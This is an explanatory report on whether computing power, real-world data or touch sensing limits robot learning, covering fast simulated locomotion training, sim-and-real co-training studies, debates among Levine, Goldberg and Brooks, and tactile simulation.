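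Training a robot to walk has since come to require much less computing. Figure says it simulates years of experience in a few hours, and it showed ten Figure 02 robots walking with the same policy and no individual tuning. This is good evidence that the policy tolerates differences between machines, but the company gives no count of falls. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) reports walking controllers for two commercial humanoids, Unitree's G1 and Booster's T1, that took 15 minutes to train on one consumer graphics card. The training included rough ground and pushes.

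Developers can add style to a robot's movements by starting from a human's. Boston Dynamics' robot Atlas performed a trick kick on a real pitch for a World Cup campaign. Boston Dynamics' *Can Football Teach a Robot to Move* explains that the company recorded a footballer in a motion-capture suit and converted the movement to fit Atlas's joints, which are arranged differently from a person's. Atlas then practised in simulation, and Tech Times' *Boston Dynamics Atlas Nails Ghost Rabona for World Cup* (2026) reports that the robot completed a year's worth of practice in 24 hours.

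Skild AI has tried to do without human examples in the last stage of training. In its *Physical Self-Play* (2026), a humanoid plays soccer against recent versions of itself in NVIDIA's simulator, with scoring as its only objective. Its opponents improve as it does, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing new exercises. The company says the robot learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle because these skills helped it score. After 140 simulated years, the company moved the policy to a real robot, which played a match on video.

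Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the policy started from a model Skild AI had already trained on other data and first practised dribbling and kicking drills, each with its own reward and a human movement to copy. Skild AI has not disclosed the elapsed time, the computing power or the number of parallel matches, but simulating 140 years would take about 12 days with 4,096 robots running in parallel at real speed. Skild AI also gives no score or success rate for the real robot, so the video shows that transfer is possible but not how well the robot plays.

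Google DeepMind had already trained miniature humanoids to play one-on-one soccer in simulation and moved the policies to real robots. Science News Explores' *Soccer-playing robots show how nimble AI-powered machines can be* describes how the researchers varied friction and added random delays to the sensor readings. *RoboNaldo* measures soccer skill on hardware, which is rarer. A real Unitree G1 kicked hard but not yet accurately. The ball left its foot at up to 13 metres a second, but shots at a target three metres away missed by 0.73 metres on average from a free kick and by 0.86 metres with a moving ball.

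NVIDIA trained a navigation policy called COMPASS entirely in simulation to steer robots of different shapes. It succeeded in about 80% of 20 real-world trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

### When training takes minutes

SuperMimic is the strongest evidence that computing power can replace robot data, and that developers may soon need much less computing power. SONIC, a humanoid controller from NVIDIA, used PPO to learn to imitate human movement over seven days on 128 graphics processors. Liao and colleagues found that SuperMimic surpassed SONIC's average return after three hours on one processor.

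The algorithm saves time by training the policy in a second, faster simulator. First, 4,096 robots practise in an ordinary physics simulator, and a neural network learns from their experience to predict how the robot's body will move after each command. The policy practises inside this learned world model for 32 steps at a time, or about two-thirds of a second, while a second network estimates the reward beyond that point. The world model runs more than ten times faster than the physics simulator. It is also differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate directly how a small change in a command would change the reward, whereas PPO has to estimate this from many noisy attempts. With this calculation, the policy needed about 64 times fewer practice steps in the world model than PPO did to reach the same return.

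After three hours of training, SuperMimic failed on 25 of 129,514 recorded movements, compared with 179 for SONIC. After 9.8 hours on two processors, SuperMimic failed on none. But both systems had trained on these movements, so the test measures how completely they learned them, not how well they handle new ones. Liao and colleagues also counted failures using SuperMimic's own rule for ending a training episode, which may favour SuperMimic.

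SuperMimic used far less computing than SONIC. SONIC's seven days on 128 processors come to about 21,500 processor-hours, more than 7,000 times SuperMimic's three. SONIC ran on a different chip, NVIDIA's L40, and used 2.3 times as much motion data, but a generous correction for both still leaves a factor of more than 500. NVIDIA's own *SONIC* (2025) gives a lower figure of 9,000 processor-hours, which would reduce the uncorrected ratio to about 3,000.

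A test on a smaller set of 40 recordings is a cleaner comparison because PPO received the same movements, rewards and randomization. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) then made the SuperMimic approach faster still by running its stages at the same time on separate processors. The table shows how long each method took to reach 82% of the maximum return.

| Method | Processors | Training time |
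|---|---|---|
| PPO | Eight H100s | Reached only 72% in 18 hours |
| SuperMimic | One H100 | 1.2 hours |
| InstantTrack | One RTX 4090 | 7.4 minutes |
| BlinkMimic | One RTX 4090 | 3.4 minutes |
| XMimic | Four H100s | 0.86 minutes |

The last three had to meet the target at three checks in a row without failing on any recording, so their lead over SuperMimic is, if anything, understated. XMimic's time excludes start-up, which adds 20 seconds to three minutes. Using a better algorithm helped more than adding processors, which raised PPO's result only from 70% on four to 72% on eight.

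There is much less evidence from real robots. Liao and colleagues ran one SuperMimic policy on a Unitree G1, which performed a skipping jump, a side roll and two kinds of flip without separate tuning for each. They report no success rate over repeated attempts. Chen's results come from a simulated G1, and Bohlinger and Peters have not yet run their policies on a real one.

Liao and colleagues conclude that computing power is no longer the bottleneck to scaling up this kind of control. If they are right, Amdahl's law implies that further cuts in training time will speed up development only slightly. Suppose each round of development also includes a day of trials on a real robot. Cutting training from seven days to three hours makes the whole round about seven times faster. Cutting it further to one minute shortens the round by only another 11%. According to Chen, training this short also lets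 a developer test a change to the reward or the robot model within the same hour on one workstation.

### Why locomotion suits the recipe

A walking robot needs only a very simple simulated world. Its manufacturer already has a detailed model of its body, and the rest of the scene can be a floor. A household robot, by contrast, keeps encountering objects that nobody has modelled yet. A walking robot also uses the same body for every movement, so experience with one movement helps with the others. When Liao and colleagues increased their motion library from one hour to 264 hours, the world model's prediction error stayed about the same.

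Basic locomotion also doesn't need a camera. SuperMimic's policy takes 93 numbers as input, covering joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation, the direction of gravity and the policy's own previous command. Because it uses no images, the developer can skip rendering, and differences between simulated and real images can't affect it.

Success is also easy to score. Software can read the robot's exact speed and tilt from the simulator, reward every step, and end an episode when the robot falls. Scoring is even easier when the robot imitates a recording, because the recording provides a target at each moment. Bohlinger and Peters found that walking at a commanded speed, with no recording to follow, was harder to learn in a world model. Their policy had to look ahead about a second. With a shorter horizon of 32 steps, it never learned to avoid falling.

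Walking also tolerates small errors. A foot that lands two centimetres off target usually still holds the robot up, and the policy can correct the robot's balance at the next command, a fiftieth of a second later. Locomotion researchers have also avoided the shortage of robot data partly by using existing recordings of human movement. SONIC used 700 hours of motion capture, all recorded without a robot.

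The advantages shrink when a robot has to respond to its surroundings. Skild AI's *One Model, Any Scenario* (2025) points out that robots can do backflips and dances blind, in free space, but hardly any can reliably climb an arbitrary staircase, because each step has to match what the robot sees. Skild AI trained a policy that works from camera images and used it to climb fire escapes and walk through city parks that the policy had never seen, but the company published no success rates. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Faster, Cheaper Way to Teach a Humanoid Robot to Walk* reports that the university's humanoid also crossed surfaces that had not appeared in its training.

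SuperMimic avoids the problem by training only on flat ground. Liao and colleagues removed about 12,700 of the 142,220 recordings, mainly because those recordings involved stairs, chairs, boxes and other things the simulated world didn't contain. Most work people want from robots involves such things. Policies trained in simulation can also make real robots grasp objects, but manipulation lacks most of the advantages that make walking so easy to learn.

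Even for humanoids, the recipe takes more human work than you would expect from the training times. *AGILE* (2026), which presents tools for humanoid training, calls moving results to new robots and tasks "fragile and labor-intensive" and identifies exporting a trained policy to real hardware as a common point of failure.

### Could AI researchers improve robots at computer speed?

AI agents could take over much of this work. If a robot learns in software, an agent can write the reward function, start the training, read the results and try again without using a physical robot. Developers could run many agents at once, as they already do with simulated robots. Fan calls fully autonomous robot research the endgame for the field. On this view, robotics would become another kind of software, so automated AI research would quickly lead to capable robots.

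Agents can already do parts of the work of training robots in simulation. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent ran experiments on four-legged walking across four graphics processors. It spent much of its effort fixing faults in the simulator set-up as well as improving the policy, as human researchers often do. *HARBOR* (2026) describes a system that installs a simulator, builds the task, writes the reward and trains the policy. The system reached success rates between 88.5% and 100% on four simulated tasks in Isaac Lab. The researchers then tried policies from four simulators on real robots.

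The main objection, from Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, is that an AI company can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer but can find out whether a robot has improved only through costly real-world experiments. AI agents could build better simulators, which would reduce the number of experiments but not eliminate them. According to the essay, very good AI should also reduce the rounds of hardware prototyping, but simulation would be an imperfect substitute for seeing how a new touch-sensing material survives a month of intense use.

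*RoboBuilder* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how long these checks take. Four coding agents designed small robots to cross obstacles, choosing the parts and writing the control programs. They tried 12,774 designs in 16,427 simulations, and people built and tested the ones that passed, 135 robots in about 240 hours. At that rate, building and testing every design would have taken more than 11 years of full-time work, and simulation removed nearly all of it. But only 66% of the robots that passed in simulation worked on the real course, and the agents could not have known from the simulator alone which ones would fail. As a result, people spent about 2.7 hours on building and testing for each robot that worked.

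These numbers support both sides, because agents can explore far more designs than any workshop could build, but a real test is still necessary at the end. How much that test slows progress depends on how often designs that succeed in simulation also work when built. If 66% do, a developer builds about 1.5 robots for each one that works. At 5%, the developer would build 20, and building them would cancel most of the benefit of fast simulation.

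The final check doesn't have to involve a person, however. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* (2026) gives coding agents control of real robot arms. The agents write programs that put the objects back after each trial, which reduces the labour of resetting scenes. The programs also detect failures and try again, and the agents use the torque in the gripper as a crude sense of touch. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reports that larger teams of agents reached a working policy much faster, but used far more computing and sometimes left the robots idle, waiting for the models' output. At those times computing power was the bottleneck, even though every trial took place on a real machine. Agents can remove delays caused by people, but a robot arm still moves in real time.

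A reader replying to Inference Magazine's essay disputes the premise that robots need their own research programme. People can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot within hours, and the reader argues that a sufficiently capable AI should be able to do the same with existing robots. If so, better general AI would help robots more than better simulators would. But the AI would still need reliable control of each robot, and the number and quality of the robots would limit what it could do.

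Despite its years of simulated experience, Skild AI also expects to need the real world. It writes that there is "no substitute" for deployment, because a company learns who will repair a robot, or what happens when a factory changes its process, only after the robot has started work. With agents, the simulated part of robot development may soon take almost no time or money. The pace would then depend on how many real tests each improvement needs and how many robots are available to run them.

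## The case that real-world data remains the limit

The clearest successes of training in simulation involve walking, running and kicking a ball. Researchers who doubt that computing power can replace real data mostly point to manipulation. They agree that simulation helps, but they think recordings from the physical world limit what a robot can learn, no matter how much simulation is added.

### Levine's argument against substitutes

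Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes this case in his essay *Sporks of AGI*. He uses the spork, a cross between a spoon and a fork, as an image for data that stand in for recordings of the robot itself. These substitutes include simulation, videos of people, and data from hand-held grippers, which let a person record a task without a robot. Physical Intelligence builds its models on real robot data, so Levine has a commercial interest in the argument.

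Levine argues that a substitute for real-world data helps only where the behaviour it teaches also works on the real robot. One reader of the essay gives two examples. A simulator may get the movement of the joints right but miss unusual cases of friction, and a video of a person may show the aim of a task but not how a robot with a different body should carry it out. The developer has to guess in advance which features will carry over.

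The overlap also depends on the model. A weak network may treat a simulated mug and a real mug as the same thing, so what it learns about one applies to the other. A stronger network can notice small differences, such as shadows that are too clean, and learn a separate behaviour for each world. According to one reader's summary of the essay, less substitute data is useful as the model gets better at telling it from real data. Substitutes would then lose their value just as models become powerful enough to benefit from large datasets.

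A developer could try to hide the difference between substitute and real data, for example by giving the model less detailed images. Levine argues that this weakens the model, because it needs the same details to cope with real scenes. Readers quote Levine as calling this "lobotomizing", and by their account Levine concludes that substitutes should supplement real data, not replace it.

One reader objects that it is close to a tautology to say real-world data is the best training data for robots that will work in the real world. The useful question is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player can develop most of their game through drills before playing strong opponents, and a robot might similarly learn most of a skill in simulation before training on real-world data.

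In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Levine why robots don't learn more easily in simulators, as pilots do. Levine answered that a pilot knows the aim is to fly a real aircraft full of passengers. A model trained on several kinds of data, Levine said, learns each kind as a separate task, like someone trying to win a flying video game. He expects models to use simulation well only after they have learned a great deal from real data, just as language models needed a foundation of real text before synthetic text became useful.

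Levine also told Patel that experience a system generates for itself can't teach it anything new about the world. A hand-written simulator does contain only what its programmers knew, but a robot may lack skill rather than facts. A chess player who knows all the rules still improves with practice. Similarly, the equations of motion and a good model of the robot's body were enough to train walking policies. Levine grants that simulation allows rehearsal, so the disagreement is about tasks that depend on rules nobody has written down accurately, such as how a towel folds or how a key catches in a lock.

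### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, and a team of people and robots had taken almost a year to gather it. At that rate, gathering as much robot data as the vision-language model was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

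The estimate assumes, without established evidence, that a general-purpose robot needs as many hours of data as a language model and that an hour of robot recordings is about as useful for training as an hour of reading. It also assumes that collection never speeds up, which is the easiest assumption to relax. If the total amount of data doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years in about 17 years. A million robots each recording eight hours a day would collect that much in less than four months. At that rate, the 38,000 humanoids that manufacturers shipped in the first three quarters of 2026 would need about eight years. Goldberg's figure therefore mostly reflects how few robots are recording varied work.

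Goldberg doubts that developers can fill the gap with simulation or online video. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but Goldberg calls it "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images.

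Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. Developers would combine learned models with "good old-fashioned engineering", which splits a problem into modules, such as motion planning and noise filtering, that an engineer can test and repair separately. This could make robots reliable enough to sell, and they would then collect data as they work. Waymo's robotaxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, follow this pattern. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. The machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour and need a person's help.

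Goldberg expects pure learning from data to win eventually, so the dispute is about how to get there. According to The Robot Report, roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarize a heated debate in a companion article over whether more data or more engineering is the better route.

### What happens when developers mix the two

Co-training, which trains one policy on a mixture of simulated and real data, allows a direct test of these claims. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, ran the most thorough study, in Russ Tedrake's group at MIT. A robot arm had to push a T-shaped block across a table into a marked position, using two cameras. A person recorded the real demonstrations by teleoperation, and a planning program generated the simulated ones. The policy learned to copy both by minimizing

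α × L_real + (1 − α) × L_sim

where each L measures how far the policy's commands differ from the demonstrated ones, and α is the share of training examples that come from the real robot. With few real examples, α = 1 makes the policy memorize them. With α close to zero, the simulated examples swamp the real ones.

With 10 real demonstrations and no simulated ones, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 trials. When up to 2,000 simulated demonstrations were added, it succeeded in 14 with the best mixture of real and simulated data. With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated data raised the number of successes from 10 to 19. With 150, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials without simulated data, so adding it could not raise the number further.

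Success fell abruptly when the training data included no real demonstrations. Even a few made a large difference to a policy that otherwise trained in simulation.

To find out where simulated data stops helping, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator that had different physics and lighting, and ran 200 trials per policy. More data from the first simulator helped at first, but the gain levelled off well before 4,000 demonstrations, the largest amount tested. More data from the second simulator raised that plateau. This is good evidence for a ceiling, but only for one task and one simulator.

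The same study bears on Levine's premises about distinguishing simulation from reality. Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a policy's internal activity whether its input images were simulated or real. The classifiers were always right when using the layer that encodes the images, and right 74% to 93% of the time when using the last layer before the command. The policies therefore retained information about whether a scene was simulated or real up to the point of producing an action.

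Hiding the difference between the simulators did harm, as Levine predicts. When Wei and colleagues gave both simulators identical graphics but different physics, the policy succeeded less often. Its success recovered when they added a label identifying which simulator it was in. Identical graphics helped when the physics also matched.

But these policies could distinguish simulation from reality almost perfectly and still gained a great deal from simulated data, so Levine's pessimistic inference doesn't follow. Wei and colleagues traced the robot's actions to the most similar training examples. In one policy trained on ten times as much simulated as real data, most actions on the real robot still resembled real demonstrations. Simulated demonstrations filled in where the block reached a position that the real ones had missed. This also explains the plateau, because once simulation has filled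 those gaps, further simulated examples repeat what the policy has already learned.

Later experiments found gains of a similar size:

| Study | Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Success without simulation | Success with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 10 | Up to 2,000 | 10% | 70% |
| Wei and colleagues | 50 | Up to 2,000 | 50% | 95% |
| *Getting Out and Getting Back* | 100 | About 1,500 | 52% | 86% |

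In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), the largest gains came in conditions that the real demonstrations didn't cover, which fits the idea that simulation fills gaps in real data. The quality of the simulated data also mattered, as grounding the simulated world in the real one added 18 percentage points on average, and grounding the simulated behaviour added 10.

Tasks that require precise contact are harder. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports results for a robot inserting a peg, with 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations as training data. Ordinary co-training reached a 32.5% success rate. Adding reinforcement learning in the simulator, so that the policy also learned by trial and error, raised this to 42.5%.

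Researchers have also combined simulation with recordings of people. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that trained first on simulated and human data and then on 80 real robot recordings. It stacked bowls in unfamiliar scenes in 75% of trials, compared with 55% when all three kinds of data were mixed from the start and 45% when simulation was left out. However, Wei and colleagues had found that mixing the data worked better than training on simulation first and real data afterwards. Each bowl result comes from only 20 trials, which is too few to settle this disagreement.

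### Manipulation policies trained only in simulation

Two projects from 2026 show that policies trained without real data no longer do poorly at some manipulation tasks, so real data is not a hard limit for those tasks.

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes MolmoBot, a policy trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations. Motion-planning programs generated them in varied indoor scenes with randomized lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. They included failed grasps followed by new attempts, so the policy would learn to recover from mistakes. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 pick-and-place trials on a real arm, with objects and rooms absent from its training data. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2%.

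The gap is far too large to be chance, but the two policies use different networks, so it doesn't measure the value of the data alone. Ai2 also used its simulated data to train a copy of the older π0's network. This copy clearly beat the original π0, so the simulated data was better for these tasks than the real data. But the copy reached only 46.5%, little more than π0.5, so most of MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 seems to come from its network, or from how well that network suits the data.

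MolmoBot also benefited from another kind of real data, because its network started from a model already trained on a large collection of images, text and video. Ai2 froze the part that processes images, partly so that it wouldn't adapt to quirks of the simulator. This is a mild form of hiding the difference between simulation and reality, but the policy still beat π0.5. Levine may still be right that models need a foundation of real data, but that foundation doesn't have to include robot data.

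*SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to build simulated objects. For each type of object, agents search the web for pictures and write a program that generates many versions of it. For mugs, the program varies the height, width and handle shape. Other agents check that the range matches real mugs and that the handle is a closed loop, so the mug can hang on a hook. A person then performs a task once in the simulator, and agents adapt the movement to every version.

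The resulting policies controlled two-armed robots in three tasks: lifting a pot onto a cooktop, handing a mug from one arm to the other and hanging it up, and putting a charger in a drawer. With 10 versions of the objects and 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task, the policies averaged 57.6% on real objects. With 160 versions and 16,000 demonstrations, they averaged above 96% on every task. Dai and colleagues ran more than 5,000 real trials in all, so the results are unusually precise.

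SimScale also beat policies trained on 60 real demonstrations per task by an average of 30 percentage points. But 60 is a small number, and the real demonstrations covered a narrower range of objects. A developer with thousands of varied real demonstrations might match SimScale, but would need many people to record them. SimScale needed one demonstration per task, though the agents also used real photographs to learn what mugs look like.

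Both projects use rigid objects or ones with simple joints, like drawers, which simulators handle well. Ai2 says that soft objects and tasks with a lot of contact remain difficult to simulate. Its policy opened 78% of simulated doors, but in nine real trials it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults contributed to the failures. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 55%, still well below the simulated rate.

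Ai2 expects reliable products to need some data from the place where the robot works, including data on the robot's failures there. It presents simulation as a way to reserve real-world recordings for tasks that are hard to simulate.

### How much real data there is in 2026

Robotics companies rarely publish the size of their datasets. *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026) provides the best overview, with rough orders of magnitude for the data companies now use. Jang had argued in 2021 that testing was the bottleneck. The last two columns convert these figures into years of continuous recording and compare them with Goldberg's 100,000 years.

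| Kind of data | Hours | Years | Share of Goldberg's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person video of people | 1–9 million | 114–1,030 | 0.1–1% |
| Hand-held grippers | 100,000–900,000 | 11–103 | 0.01–0.1% |
| Teleoperated robots | 10,000–90,000 | 1–10 | 0.001–0.01% |
| Demonstrations on one specific robot | 1–9 | Less than a day | Almost none |

Teleoperated data has grown at most tenfold since Goldberg wrote, while there is now about a hundred times as much video of people as robot data. Jang once believed that household robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes, but now thinks that a model can learn general skills from other kinds of broad data and then needs only a little data from the robot it will control.

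This contradicts the view that human video and hand-held grippers are poor substitutes, as do other experiments. *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?* (Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a limited number of human demonstrations to a small robot dataset could nearly double performance in unfamiliar environments, with little loss in familiar ones. Jang also notes that the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 have begun to carry out robot tasks quite competently without specialised training.

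Levine's experience partly supports this view. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), he describes asking 33 other laboratories to share their robot data. A model trained on all of it succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the systems the laboratories had tuned for their own robots. Data from one robot can evidently help another with a different body.

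If Jang is right, developers are less short of robot data than Goldberg's estimate implies. But they have mostly made up the shortfall with recordings of people in the physical world, and Jang's list doesn't include simulation.

### Whether working robots supply useful data

Levine told Heater that real data is "not actually that costly" compared with other industrial projects, such as building a bridge. Collecting it looks impossible to academics because it takes money and work that researchers don't enjoy. Once a million robots are in use, Levine expects the problem to be deciding which data to throw away.

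Levine cites a set of household challenges that a former colleague, Benjie Holson, published in 2025 as an example of how much a small amount of data can achieve. The challenges included washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence solved almost all of them by collecting some specialised data, with no new research. But the existing model had already been trained on a large amount of real data, so this doesn't show that a small dataset would be enough on its own.

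So far, working robots supply little of the data for general-purpose models. Levine describes Physical Intelligence's deployments as experiments. One robot assembled boxes at a chocolate factory across the street from the company, and another makes coffee in the company's office. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine writes that most robot learning still relies mainly on supervised demonstrations. Learning from a robot's own experience at work is a more recent advance.

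More hours don't always help, either. Levine told Heater that a model learns little from some repetitive tasks after a few hours. The most useful jobs are those a robot does fairly well but in which it still meets new problems. This weakens Goldberg's plan somewhat. A parcel sorter handles many kinds of parcel but always does the same thing with them, so a robot may learn little about washing dishes from 22 years of sorting. Goldberg answers that a company can move step by step into neighbouring tasks, as Ambi did when it went from sorting parcels to stacking them.

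The data that robots need is also changing. According to Levine, the main difficulty two years earlier was getting basic movements to work, but now it is often judgment. In one test, a robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away dirty. A person can correct that mistake by saying what the robot should have done, without teleoperating it. Such corrections are much easier to collect than demonstrations, but someone still has to see the robot make the mistake.

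### An exchange rate between simulated and real data

Wei and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how many simulated demonstrations are worth one real one. They found that a policy's error on new examples followed a power law,

E = C × S^(−a) × R^(−b)

where S is the number of simulated demonstrations, R the number from the target world, and C a constant. For the test loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes but measured on demonstrations held out of training, a was 0.332 and b was 0.397. For the error in the predicted actions, a was 0.285 and b was 0.587. Doubling the simulated data therefore cut the action error by about 18%, and doubling the data from the target world cut it by about 33%.

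Comparing the effect of one more demonstration of each kind gives the exchange rate:

(b / a) × (S / R)

The rate depends on how much of each kind the developer already has:

| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations worth one real one |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 500 | 4–7 |
| 50 | 500 | 12–21 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 48–82 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 240–410 |

The lower figure in each range is based on test loss and the higher one on action error. Both come from the experiments that used a second simulator in place of the real world, so the figures for a real robot could differ.

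The trials on the real arm give a rougher figure. Without simulation, success rose from 50% with 50 real demonstrations to 100% with 150. If success rose in a straight line between those points, the robot would have needed about 90 real demonstrations to reach 70%. With simulation it needed only 10, so simulation replaced about 80 real demonstrations. The best mixture used either 500 or 2,000 simulated demonstrations, so each real one was worth between about 6 and 25 simulated ones. This figure is lower than the rate for the next demonstration after the gains from simulation have begun to level off, because it is an average over the whole batch.

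No single rate can apply to every task. The power law implies that the error becomes infinite with no real data (R = 0), however much simulation is used. SimScale's results with pots and mugs disprove this for objects that a simulator models well. For peg insertion, the robot still failed more than half the time with ten simulated demonstrations for every real one.

Where the formula holds, cheap simulation raises the value of real data relative to simulated data. If a developer with 50 real demonstrations goes from 500 simulated ones to 2,000, the next real demonstration becomes worth four times as many simulated ones as before. Once simulated data costs almost nothing, the developer's best investment is often a few more real recordings, chosen to cover what the simulator gets wrong.

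## The case that sensors and hands are the limit

A recording contains only what the robot's sensors picked up, which for most robots means camera images and joint positions, with little or no touch data. Some roboticists think the real limit is the robot's sensors and hands. They argue that no amount of data recorded without touch, real or simulated, can teach a skill that depends on touch, and that no policy can fit a wide gripper into a narrow sleeve.

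### Brooks's argument

Rodney Brooks makes the best-known version of this case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). His companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robots Baxter and Sawyer. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

Brooks starts with the success of machine learning in speech, images and text. He argues that engineers first prepared the data for these systems, which people often describe as learning "end to end", from raw data to finished answer. A typical speech system samples the sound 16,000 times a second, cuts it into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Telephone engineers developed much of this processing to preserve what a distant listener needs. Image networks apply the same learned filters at every position in a picture, a structure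 that imitates the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text split into pieces from a standard set of about 50,000, and writing is an old technology for storing language. In all three cases, people already knew how to capture the signal, store it and replay it somewhere else.

The second premise is that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. The four kinds differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles with the box, drops matches and takes about four times as long.

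The third premise is that nobody has a comparable tradition of recording touch. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were training humanoids on videos of people, which Brooks considers the wrong data. He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing, because a policy turns the current sensor readings into an action, whereas a person seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* adds that the dexterity of robots in real use may improve markedly but will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

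The premise about engineered data is weaker than it looks, because many image models since 2020 have dropped the cortex-like filters and learn from plain patches of the picture. They still need pictures, so Brooks's point about captured signals holds. The match videos show that touch makes the task much faster, but they don't show that touch is necessary, since the woman did light the match. However, she could still feel with the rest of her hand, and most robots lack that sense.

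The premise about recording is becoming less true. *Learning dexterity from humans* describes an early glove whose 548 sensors recorded about 135,000 frames of a hand touching 26 objects. That dataset is small compared with the millions of labelled photographs that image networks were trained on, and the glove measured only forces perpendicular to the skin. Brooks praises a more recent device from MIT, in which a robot hand sits about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand and copies its movements. The robot hand's touch sensors record each contact while the wearer feels the forces on the robot hand's joints. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites several models that learn from many kinds of touch sensor at once. Figure has also moved towards Brooks's position, because its Helix 02 takes touch readings from the fingertips.

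### Simulating a sense that most robots lack

If Brooks is right, a simulator has to model touch as well as sight and movement. Simulating a touch sensor requires more detail than the contact forces an ordinary physics simulator computes, because the sensor's reading depends on how a soft surface bulges, stretches and shears across the whole area of contact. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes fast, accurate touch simulation as a long-standing obstacle to learning tasks with a lot of contact.

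Developers simulate touch in two main ways. One divides the soft pad into thousands of small elements and solves for the deformation of each, which is accurate but slow. *Tac2Real* (2026) describes a simulator that speeds this up by spreading the work over many graphics processors. Policies trained in it by trial and error succeed at a high rate on a real robot without further training. The other method simulates every object as rigid, then estimates the force at each sensing point on the skin from how far the point has sunk into the object, the angle of the surface, and the speed of the object.

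*Tactile Genesis* (Chung, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method to simulate more than 20,000 hands at once on one graphics processor. Its software is 3 to 20 times faster than earlier touch simulators and can imitate the faults of real sensors, such as drifting readings, dead sensing points and signals that leak from one point to the next.

Its accuracy is still limited. One common sensor, GelSight, has a camera behind a soft pad and tracks how dots on the pad move. Chung and colleagues tuned three simulators to match images from a real GelSight and compared the remaining errors in the dots' movement:

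| Simulator | Error when pressing | Error when dragging |
|---|---|---|
| FOTS | 51% | 21% |
| HydroShear | 40% | 22% |
| Tactile Genesis | 33% | 17% |

Such errors matter less if a policy needs only coarse information. To find out what it needs, Chung and colleagues trained simulated hands to turn an object on the palm, move an object into a target pose and spin a screwdriver. A teacher policy first learned each task with perfect knowledge of the object's position. Student policies then learned to copy the teacher using only joint readings and one type of simulated touch.

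Students with no touch sensing did worst on every task, even compared with those that sensed only whether each point was in contact. Sensor location mattered more than sensor type. Students with sensors only on the fingertips, the arrangement most commercial hands support, did much worse than those with sensors over the whole hand. About 200 sensing points were enough, roughly one for every 85 receptors in human skin. The policies also transferred to a real hand, the XHand1.

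This is good evidence that many commercial hands have their sensors in the wrong places, and that robots may need far fewer than 17,000 receptors. But the students had no cameras, so the experiment doesn't show that touch is more useful than a good view of the hand. The results could also understate the value of fine detail that the simulator models badly.

The study also shows how simulation can ease a hardware bottleneck. To compare eight types of touch sensor on real hands, a laboratory would have to build or buy each one and repeat the training with it. In a simulator, it can change the sensor in software and build only the best version. The sensor was clearly the limit in one test, in which a simulated hand had to find the one hot ball among eight. The hand failed with sensing surfaces as insensitive as those on current robots and succeeded only with a surface that conducted heat as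 well as aluminium.

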